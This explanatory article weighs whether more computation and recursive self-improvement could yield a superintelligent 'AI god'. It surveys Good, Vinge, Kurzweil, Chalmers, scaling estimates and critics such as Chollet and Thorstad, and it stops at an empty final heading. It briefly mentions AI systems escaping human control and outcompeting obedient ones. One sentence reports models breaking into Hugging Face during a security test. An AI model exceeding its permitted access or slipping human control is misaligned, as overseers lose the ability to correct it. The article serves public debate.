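# Could extra computation turn an AI into a vastly superhuman "AI god"?

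## What is claimed when people speak of an AI god, superintelligence or a singularity

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost all cognitive domains. Some forecasters expect it within years, as a result of far more computation (the processing that chips do) and AI systems that take over the research on their successors. Others think the gains will run out well before that point, or that AI will become very powerful without any sudden acceleration. "AI god" and "god-like AI" are informal names for the most extreme outcome, a single AI system vastly better than humanity at nearly everything.

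Definitions of superintelligence differ in how far the machine must surpass people. In announcing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford Martin School (2014) described it only as machine brains surpassing general human intelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) quotes a stricter definition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the technology: AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gave CBS News a more demanding example, an AI or cluster of AIs smarter than all 8 billion people together. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers requires a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system could beat every physicist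 and every lawyer at their own work and still achieve less than all of humanity working together.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. It could lead to an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, accelerating growth in AI capability. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this roughly as advances that would otherwise take years arriving within months or less. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) counts even cases where humans still do almost all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out, as recursive self-improvement. In that broad sense it has already begun, but Chan and colleagues say that productivity gains have not yet reached the level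 an explosion would need.

### Good's argument

The idea of an explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many later writers date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The rest follows in a few steps:

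1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at designing machines than any person is.
3. If people designed that machine, it can design something better than people could, and so something better than itself.
4. Its successor is in the same position, and so is the successor after that.

Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

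Good only implied that the last step of his argument repeats. Chalmers made the repetition explicit and restated the argument as three premises: there will be AI at the human level, then AI beyond the most intelligent human, then AI far beyond that. He added the condition that nothing, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban, stops the people or machines involved from using their abilities. He also conceded that the argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared across systems, which a critic might deny.

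The weak point in Good's argument is the move from "better" to "far better". Suppose the first machine improves on its designers by 10 points on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, as Good's steps require, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. Whether real improvements shrink like this or grow is an empirical question that Good's reasoning cannot settle.

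History hasn't settled the question either. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) counts the sixty years without an intelligence explosion against the whole idea, which it calls an elegant theoretical possibility that no one has ever observed. This is a fair objection to the forecasts but a weaker one to the argument, which starts from a machine that designs machines better than any person can, because nobody had such a machine in those years.

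### What Vinge and Kurzweil added

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supplied the name "singularity". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI itself, large computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological enhancement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that once it arrived, people would have to discard their existing models of the future.

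Vinge also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human's but runs much faster. A strongly superhuman mind differs in the quality of its thought, and he doubted that speed alone would produce one. He suggested that a dog's mind might never reach a human insight, even if it were sped up enough to live through a thousand years of experience. He thought strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the singularity. Religious language came into the subject early. Good wrote of a "deus ex machina", and Vinge of a universe filled with "benevolent gods", by which he meant superhuman machines with built-in rules that kept them obedient to people. He called this a wonderful dream but doubted it would last, because competition would favour more capable machines without such rules.

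The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide readership in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. When one method reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did, another takes over, so a series of S-shaped curves adds up to continued exponential growth. Kurzweil put the brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020, and set the singularity at 2045. He calculated that machine intelligence would by then have about a billion times the power of all human brains, and he expected people to merge with it. Although he relied on hardware trends more than almost anyone, he did not think computation was enough, because engineers would also have to scan the brain and learn how it works.

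### Three meanings of "singularity"

By the 2000s the word meant different things to different people. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the uses into three schools:

- Accelerating change, which he associated with Kurzweil: technical progress feeds on itself and speeds up, in the strong version along curves smooth enough to date future inventions.
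- The event horizon, associated with Vinge: nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear, since a person would have to be as smart as they are to know what they would do.
- The intelligence explosion, associated with Good: smarter minds build still smarter ones.

Yudkowsky complained that the strong versions of the singularity claims contradict one another, although the mild versions are mutually supportive. For example, someone who extends today's trend in chip performance to 2099 is predicting a period that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. The forecast also assumes a steady pace of progress, which an intelligence explosion would break.

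Writers do not always keep these meanings separate. Vinge's essay describes a runaway as well as a limit on prediction, and more recent usage is looser still. Elon Musk said in February 2025 that humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity", and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in June that year that humanity had already passed it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) takes the metaphor to mean a point of no return, at which a system can improve itself without help. That claim differs from Vinge's, and a statement about "the singularity" is hard to test until the speaker specifies which claim they mean.

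All three draw on a mathematical usage, in which a singularity is a point where a quantity grows without limit. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls a well-known case from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the formula N(t) ∝ 1/(t* − t) to two millennia of world population. As the date t approaches t*, the denominator shrinks towards zero and N grows without limit. They put t* at Friday, 13 November 2026, but world population remains finite. Yudkowsky gave an AI version in 1996, which Chalmers quotes. It says that if AI designers need two years of their own working time to double computing speed, the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. Chalmers notes that physical limits rule this out. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. Researchers who use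 such formulas usually mean that growth could follow the curve for a while, over a very large range of capability, before something stops it.

### What computation can buy

"More computation" is also less specific than it sounds, because a developer can spend it in at least four ways.

The most familiar use of extra computation is a larger training run. Training compute is the computation used to build a model. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its training compute, size or data. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of its GPT models until GPT-5 broke the pattern.

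A developer can also spend computation on running a finished model, called inference compute. The model can think for longer, working through intermediate steps, trying alternatives and checking them before it answers. The developer can also run more copies, or faster ones. More copies help most when the work splits into independent pieces, and much less when each step has to wait for the one before. Ord expresses the amount of AI labour as L = C × A, where C is the computation devoted to it and A is the efficiency of the software, so doubling the efficiency doubles the labour the same chips can support. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at AI research, at running costs like today's, the chips of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

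The remaining use of compute is experiments, which test research ideas, usually at smaller scale, before a developer commits to a large run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of released models. The shares for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. The rest of the spending at all three companies includes synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments, and three companies are a small sample.

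These uses compete for the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025, and that in 2025 the company split it roughly evenly between research and serving its users. A chip running an AI researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time. Anyone who forecasts that more computation will produce superintelligence therefore has to specify how that computation will be divided among these uses.

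### Five claims in one

To say that extra computation will turn an AI into a god is to make five claims at once:

- AI comes to exceed people in most domains.
- It exceeds them vastly.
- Extra computation is enough to get it there.
- It happens fast.
- The result is one system and not many.

Each claim can be true or false without the others. Breadth is already in dispute. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News in September 2026 that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans, and Chan and colleagues allow that AI could become superhuman in cyber operations or mathematics long before it becomes superhuman in general. On whether computation suffices, Chalmers believed in 2010 that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that hardware was a poor guide to the date. He still thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100 and took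 the argument for superintelligence seriously. He also counted decades as "soon" at each step, whereas Chan and colleagues speak of months.

Accounts also differ on the number of systems. Good wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine" in the singular, while current accounts describe a workforce with millions of members, and several companies are trying to build such a workforce. Ord points out that very fast self-improvement would widen the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. Someone who expects such speed therefore has more reason to expect a single winner.

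Someone can consistently accept that AI will exceed people in most domains and reject the other four claims. Suppose an economist expects AI to outperform the best professionals at most office work, including diagnosis, contract law and programming, by 2040. She thinks the margin will be modest in many of these jobs, because a diagnosis cannot be better than correct. She expects the improvement to take fifteen years and to depend on new algorithms and on data from hospitals and courts as well as on chips. She also expects a dozen competing systems to be on the market at the end of it.

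The main views combine these claims differently. Some forecasters hold that computation and self-improvement together could produce a vastly superhuman AI, perhaps within a few years. Others hold that no amount of computation would do so, because the returns to computation or intelligence run out first. A third group expects AI to become very powerful and change the economy without any explosion. Some researchers, whatever they forecast, object to the words "god" and "singularity" as sensational.

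## The case that computation could produce a vastly superhuman AI

The case starts with the human brain, which evolved under constraints that do not apply to machines. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and the brain has to run on energy from food. An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, and its cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second.

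AI companies are now investing in data centres that draw a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million human brains. Their processors run through billions of cycles a second. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 million metres per second, so a signal can cross a kilometre-long site in 5 microseconds, leaving aside delays at the switches, while a nerve signal needs about 1,500 microseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Owners can also expand a data centre by building more halls.

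Brains do much more with the power they get, so a data centre that uses 50 million times as much power as a brain is not 50 million times as intelligent as a person. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, roughly estimates that a person's learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training the first AI as good as top human experts might take 10^29, or 100,000 times as many. People who expect superintelligence see that gap as room for improvement. Forethought guesses that better software could close it and then learn 10 million times as efficiently as a brain. Better chips might add another factor of a million, and building more chips a factor of 100,000 before the energy available on Earth ran short. All these numbers are very uncertain, but they would have to be far off for AI to be limited to the human level.

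Mathematical theory does not single out the human level either. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers at Google DeepMind, rely on a measure of intelligence that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system under test and μ is an environment, meaning a situation together with a task. V is the reward the system can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Programs that approximate AIXI improve with more computation, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts for small gains. The theory therefore allows scores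 far above human level but doesn't show how to reach them with a feasible amount of computation. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together.

### Speed, number and quality

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways a mind could surpass ours. The simplest is speed, as in Vinge's weakly superhuman minds. At 10,000 times human speed, such a mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could fit about a thousand years of thinking into one working day. The advantage shrinks whenever the mind has to wait for the outside world. A biologist running a million times faster than a person would experience the overnight growth of a cell culture as a wait of more than a thousand years.

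Bostrom's second route is to increase the number of minds. He called the result a collective superintelligence, made up of many unremarkable minds that together far outperform any group that exists today. Companies and scientific fields already achieve things that no member could achieve alone, but they grow slowly because a new researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate. A developer can copy a trained AI, including everything it remembers, onto any machine that is powerful enough. Genewein and colleagues apply this to an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that keeping chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A developer with AI researchers could start 18 times as many copies within hours by taking chips from other work.

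The third route, quality, is the hardest to describe. Bostrom meant a mind as far above ours as ours is above a chimpanzee's. A million chimpanzees thinking at a million times their normal speed would presumably never invent calculus. Vinge similarly doubted that a dog would gain a human insight by thinking faster.

More computation fairly directly allows AI minds to run faster and in greater numbers, but it improves their quality only through larger training runs and better algorithms, with no guarantee of how much. Bostrom argued that any one of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. On this view, a large and fast workforce of ordinary minds would be enough to begin with, provided it could work out how to build a better mind.

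### Chalmers on proportional gains

Chalmers gave the most careful defence of the idea that such improvements would add up. He thought human-level AI would probably lead to something better, because people would probably create the first human-level AI by a method they could extend. Developers who have trained a clever AI can try to make a cleverer one with more chips, more data or a better algorithm, whereas parents have no similar way to produce a cleverer child.

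The weakest step in Good's argument was the move from "better" to "far better". Chalmers supported it with a premise he called the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a system is 10% more capable than its designers, the thesis implies that it can design a successor at least 10% more capable than itself, and so on. At 10% per generation, the newest system is about 11 times as capable as the original designers after 25 generations and about 117 times as capable after 50. The thesis rules out a series in which the gains halve each time.

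Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. The gap in ability between them is small next to the gap between a person and a mouse, yet Turing helped to design the computer and the average person designs nothing of the kind. Chalmers thought a 10% gain in ability would, if anything, lead to gains of more than 10% in the next generation. The comparison is fairly weak evidence for this. Turing worked on a new subject, when the easy discoveries were still to be made. A designer who is 10% better also makes less progress if the next improvement is 20% harder to find. Chalmers thought denying the thesis was the most promising way to resist his conclusion.

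He also offered a version that does not need a single scale of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, so that a system with more of it is proportionately better at creating systems with still more, and it requires that enough growth in this ability brings growth in the others people care about. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for the first ability, and the others include medicine, engineering and strategy. Most current arguments have this form.

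### The argument in 2026

Genewein and colleagues set an unusually high bar for superintelligence. Their example is a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and works at least ten times faster. The experts may use only 2010 technology, so they cannot win by building a superintelligence first.

They see four ways to reach it, which could all operate at once: more computation and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI. They estimate growth from the first by multiplying three yearly trends. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms need about a third of the previous year's computation for the same result. Together these multiply effective computation by 11.25 a year, which they round down to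 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, so a developer who can run one copy of a system today could run more copies than there are people. If spending stopped growing, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still cut costs at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 after ten years.

The authors say that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out", but they don't predict it. They name seven possible obstacles, from a shortage of training data to a deliberate slowdown, and regard the importance of these obstacles as an open question. They also deny that a superintelligence would be all-knowing or all-powerful. It would still have to wait for physical experiments, pay for energy and work with imprecise measurements.

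Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, focus on AI that improves AI. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to reach a data centre. Technology has long had feedback loops, such as better chips running better tools for designing chips. But the group expects AI to replace people in a growing share of the research, so each advance will speed up more of the work that leads to the next one.

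They support this with a thought experiment: if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would slow dramatically, so a much larger and faster workforce could speed it up substantially. This inference is less safe than it looks, because companies staff their most important projects first and would have to assign additional researchers to projects they had ranked lower. Chan and colleagues list such diminishing returns as one of four sources of friction. The others are limited computation and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

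Their most striking figure assumes that most of that friction is absent. If AI did all the research, returns to research stayed at their historical central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. They describe the evidence as preliminary and in places mixed. They conclude that a coherent route to an intelligence explosion fits what is known so far, but they do not say that an explosion is certain, and they give no probability for it.

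### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, goes much further. Early in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. That November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

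He changed his mind because of mathematics, where in about three years AI went from unreliable addition to solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. He thinks this happened because a computer can check an answer in mathematics, so an AI can practise on thousands of problems and learn from each result. AI research offers the same kind of feedback, because a researcher who changes a training method can measure whether the new model makes fewer errors on text it has not seen.

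Patel argues that AI research may suit machines even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, and current systems have shown little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. AI companies, by contrast, mostly want to know what works. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew about its main ingredient. On this account, the field advances through persistence and combining known ideas, both of which AI already does well.

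Cindy Wu objected that most of the work in building general AI lies in deciding what to measure, and that systems learn to exploit a poor measure without improving at the ability it is meant to track. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered by listing measures he thinks would track general ability, including how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen and whether an AI trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He added that improvements on one task tend to carry over to others. The transformer, built for translation, also turned out to work for images.

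This reply answers only part of the objection. Developers can quickly measure a model's error on unseen text, but that measure covers only the first stage of training. The other tests come closer to what people mean by intelligence, but developers can run them only on a finished model. Genewein and colleagues consider fast, reliable testing of general ability beyond the human level an unsolved problem that could halt self-improvement. Patel admits that today's systems have uneven abilities, and says the latest GPT model can solve famous mathematical problems but cannot edit his videos. He claims that narrow skill at AI research would be enough to produce successors without that weakness.

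Other forecasters who take an intelligence explosion seriously differ widely in their confidence:

- Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He called this a reluctant view.
- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.
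- Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil discussed the odds of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo's figure is above 50% and Erdil's about 20%.

These forecasts concern different events, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Most also cover only AI that matches or beats individual experts. Reaching Genewein and colleagues' system, which outperforms tens of thousands of experts at once, requires a further argument about numbers.

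### From chips to researchers

Suppose a company sets aside a million chips to run AI researchers, and each chip generates 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per second. The company would produce 8.64 trillion tokens a day, close to the 10 trillion that Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI could generate.

Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as a day's work by one researcher. That is the average output of AI models in test runs of up to eight hours on AI research problems. Dividing 8.64 trillion tokens by 500,000 gives the equivalent of about 17 million researchers, at a company that employs a few thousand human ones. In 2024, the *Situational Awareness* chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* had already forecast the equivalent of more than 100,000 times the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory, which also comes to tens of millions.

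The company can run fewer AI researchers at a higher speed. Patel, quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, says that today's AI systems work at about ten times human speed. He estimates that an automated researcher working nights and weekends would do about 50 times as much each week as a human one. Working at ten times human speed for all 168 hours of the week, rather than 40, gives a multiple of 42, which is close to his estimate. At that pace, the same tokens would support about 580,000 AI researchers instead of 17 million working at human speed.

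Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile the result is:

| Assumption changed | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 17 million |
| Half the chips go to experiments | 8.6 million |
| A researcher-day takes 50,000 tokens | 173 million |
| A researcher-day takes 5 million tokens | 1.7 million |
| An expert-level AI costs 100 times as much per token | 173,000 |
| Each AI researcher-day needs an hour of checking by one of 5,000 staff | 40,000 |

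The two token figures are the ends of Chan and colleagues' range, and the answer varies by a factor of 100 between them. The last two rows are illustrations for testing the assumption behind the whole calculation, that the AI is already an expert and costs no more to run than today's systems. If people have to check the work, their working hours limit the output, and extra chips don't raise it. At one hour of checking per researcher-day, five thousand people working eight hours a day can check at most 40,000 researcher-days of work daily.

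AI systems have not reached that standard. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves finished models. When agents fail at about two-thirds of day-long tasks, somebody has to check their work to find the failures. The figure of 500,000 tokens is also a problem, because an AI that runs for eight hours has not necessarily done what a researcher does in eight hours. The calculation is a reasonable guide to how large the workforce could become after AI reaches expert level, but not to when that will happen.

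### Are many copies a greater mind?

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still object that the number of copies is the wrong measure. Seventeen million copies of a competent scientist might produce many competent papers and never arrive at general relativity. Chan and colleagues concede that mediocre researchers, however many there are, may be unable to replace one genius. They mention this as a reason why gains in ability could matter more than their model allows, but it is equally a reason to distrust estimates based on the number of researchers.

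One reply is that superintelligence should be judged by results, and organisations get results that individuals cannot. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence. Such a group could also cooperate better than people do. An AI chief executive could almost literally talk to every employee, and identical copies could share what they learn without teaching one another. Patel similarly argues that AI systems have collective advantages unrelated to raw IQ, since they can be copied and merged.

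A group of people benefits from the differences between its members as well as from dividing the work, but Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question whether copies of one model can supply those differences. If 10,000 copies checking a proof share a blind spot, they will all miss a mistake that two mathematicians with different training might catch.

The objection is strongest where progress needs a new concept. Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind authors, suspects that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Patel proposes nearly the same test as a measure of progress. If Lerchner is right, each copy might stay near human level,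 but a large group of copies could still do far more than any human organisation.

The other reply, which follows Bostrom, is that the copies do not have to be a greater mind if they can build one. Whether they can depends on the kind of work required. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI algorithms have improved largely through many small changes that add up, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. A large workforce of ordinary researchers is well suited to finding small changes, so the reply is stronger for AI research than for a field like fundamental physics, where a million small improvements to Newton's theory would not have produced Einstein's.

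## The case that no amount of computation makes a god

Arguments for superintelligence usually assume that intelligence is a quantity an AI can have more and more of, like horsepower in an engine. Some critics deny this. Others accept it but doubt that an AI's intelligence would keep growing, or that extra intelligence would bring much extra power. Extra computation also barely helps with some problems in mathematics and physics, no matter who is trying to solve them.

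### Is intelligence one quantity?

Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, complained that technical people picture intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels, running from small animals to geniuses. That picture makes it easy to imagine an intelligence further along the line than any genius. Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks minds differ along many dimensions, so he calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept" (quoted in Leonhard, 2017, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*).

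François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, went further in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, denying that general intelligence exists. He argued that an animal's intelligence is specialized for being that kind of animal, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when performance is averaged over all possible problems.

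Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter made a related argument in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), after Sam Altman said on a podcast that we are now in the singularity. They write that there is "no single ladder" for humans and machines to climb. Today's models outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract but fail at some things any child can do.

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to Chollet within days in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those set in worlds where the past tells you nothing about the future. Our world has patterns, and some methods can find more of them than others. Yudkowsky used three ways of predicting a coin as an illustration:

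- A fixed rule gives heads a 73% chance every time. It is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about 67%. This rule can learn the bias of any coin.
- A person can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, and predict each result almost perfectly. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads.

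Each predictor works on a wider range of coins than the one before, although none works on every possible sequence. In the same rough sense, people are more general than octopuses, and the theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than people.

Kelly's point that intelligence has many dimensions does not rule this out either. A decathlete who beats a casual jogger in all ten events is the better athlete, however the events are weighted. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours, but denies that the singularity is imminent.

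The critics have a stronger case against claims about how much smarter an AI could be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others. If they are right, "a thousand times smarter than a person" has no clear meaning until someone names the tasks. This is a problem for Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, but not for the version of his argument that needs only one self-amplifying ability, such as skill at AI research.

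Chollet has since restated his objection in a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. He describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, since after a certain point the ball is already very round. Towell agrees that intelligence is not a single number but considers the post mostly wrong. Even if the bound exists, someone would have to show that people are already close to it. The bound also limits only how much a system learns from each piece of experience, so a machine that learned as efficiently as a person could still read a million times as many books.

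Riemer and Peter's second objection is that today's models cannot make themselves smarter. A model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed while people use it. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, they learned nothing from doing so. AI helps write code and generate training data, but people start the training runs. This objection works well against the claim that a singularity is already under way, but less well against Good's argument, in which a machine designs a better machine without having to alter itself. A model with fixed parameters could do that, and needing a person to start the next training run would only delay the process.

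### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may approach the human level. Thorstad disputes the next assumption, that AI's intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes 20.

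He regards sustained growth of the kind an explosion requires as an extraordinary claim that needs unusually strong evidence. He also gives several reasons to expect a slowdown:

- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the algorithm becomes at most ten times faster.
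- Hardware runs into physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.
- Performance grows more slowly than computation. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, in which computation grew exponentially and performance only linearly.

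Thorstad then asks whether the best-known arguments for an explosion overcome these doubts. He dismisses Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person as one data point from the earliest days of computing. He spends longer on Bostrom, who proposed this relationship:

Rate of intelligence growth = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Suppose the AI does the design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, the growth rate is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the growth rate is proportional to I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence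 grows at a constant rate.

In Bostrom's explosive example, recalcitrance falls and intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. He supported the assumption of falling recalcitrance with the history of computing, supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, citing an estimate by Bloom and his co-authors that chip research rose eighteenfold. Chip capacity is also a poor measure of intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. With these corrections, the history suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

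Thorstad is right that Bostrom gave no good evidence for an intelligence explosion, but rising difficulty does not by itself prevent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives that AI progress accelerates if, roughly, the research workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Suppose each doubling of AI efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research as the last but also doubles the AI workforce. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before, so a first doubling of 12 months leads to a second of 9 months and a third of less than 7. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much research, it would last 25% longer than the one before and progress would slow down. Thorstad's examples from medicine and chips do not establish that AI software progress will slow down, because in neither field did the discoveries enlarge the research workforce.

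The evidence on performance is also less clear than it looks. Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means the stronger player should score about ten points for every point the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 points each decade therefore makes linear progress in Elo points, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, improving tenfold each decade. Weather forecasting supports Thorstad better, because each extra day of useful forecast is the same length as the last.

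Chollet also relies on bottlenecks. He accepts that systems can improve themselves, but argues in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, an interview clip, that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) treats the long-term future of technology as depending on whether bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, which would lead to stagnation, or more slowly, which would lead to a singularity. Yudkowsky answered that people often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy did not stop growing when some medieval resource ran short. He also thought a bottleneck could still allow enormous change. If AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times faster but their computers did not, he guessed that they might make 50 years of progress in one year.

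Ord finds that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. If every trip around the feedback loop takes the same time, for example, no amount of improvement per trip will produce it. But he also describes growth that is faster than exponential without heading to infinity at any date, so a defender of the intelligence explosion does not need the extreme model that Thorstad criticises most. In an interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad complains that people retreat to weaker versions of the hypothesis when challenged. Those versions are worth considering, but they support weaker conclusions. For example, evidence that research could go 50 times faster for a while is not evidence that a machine could be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

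### Intelligence and power

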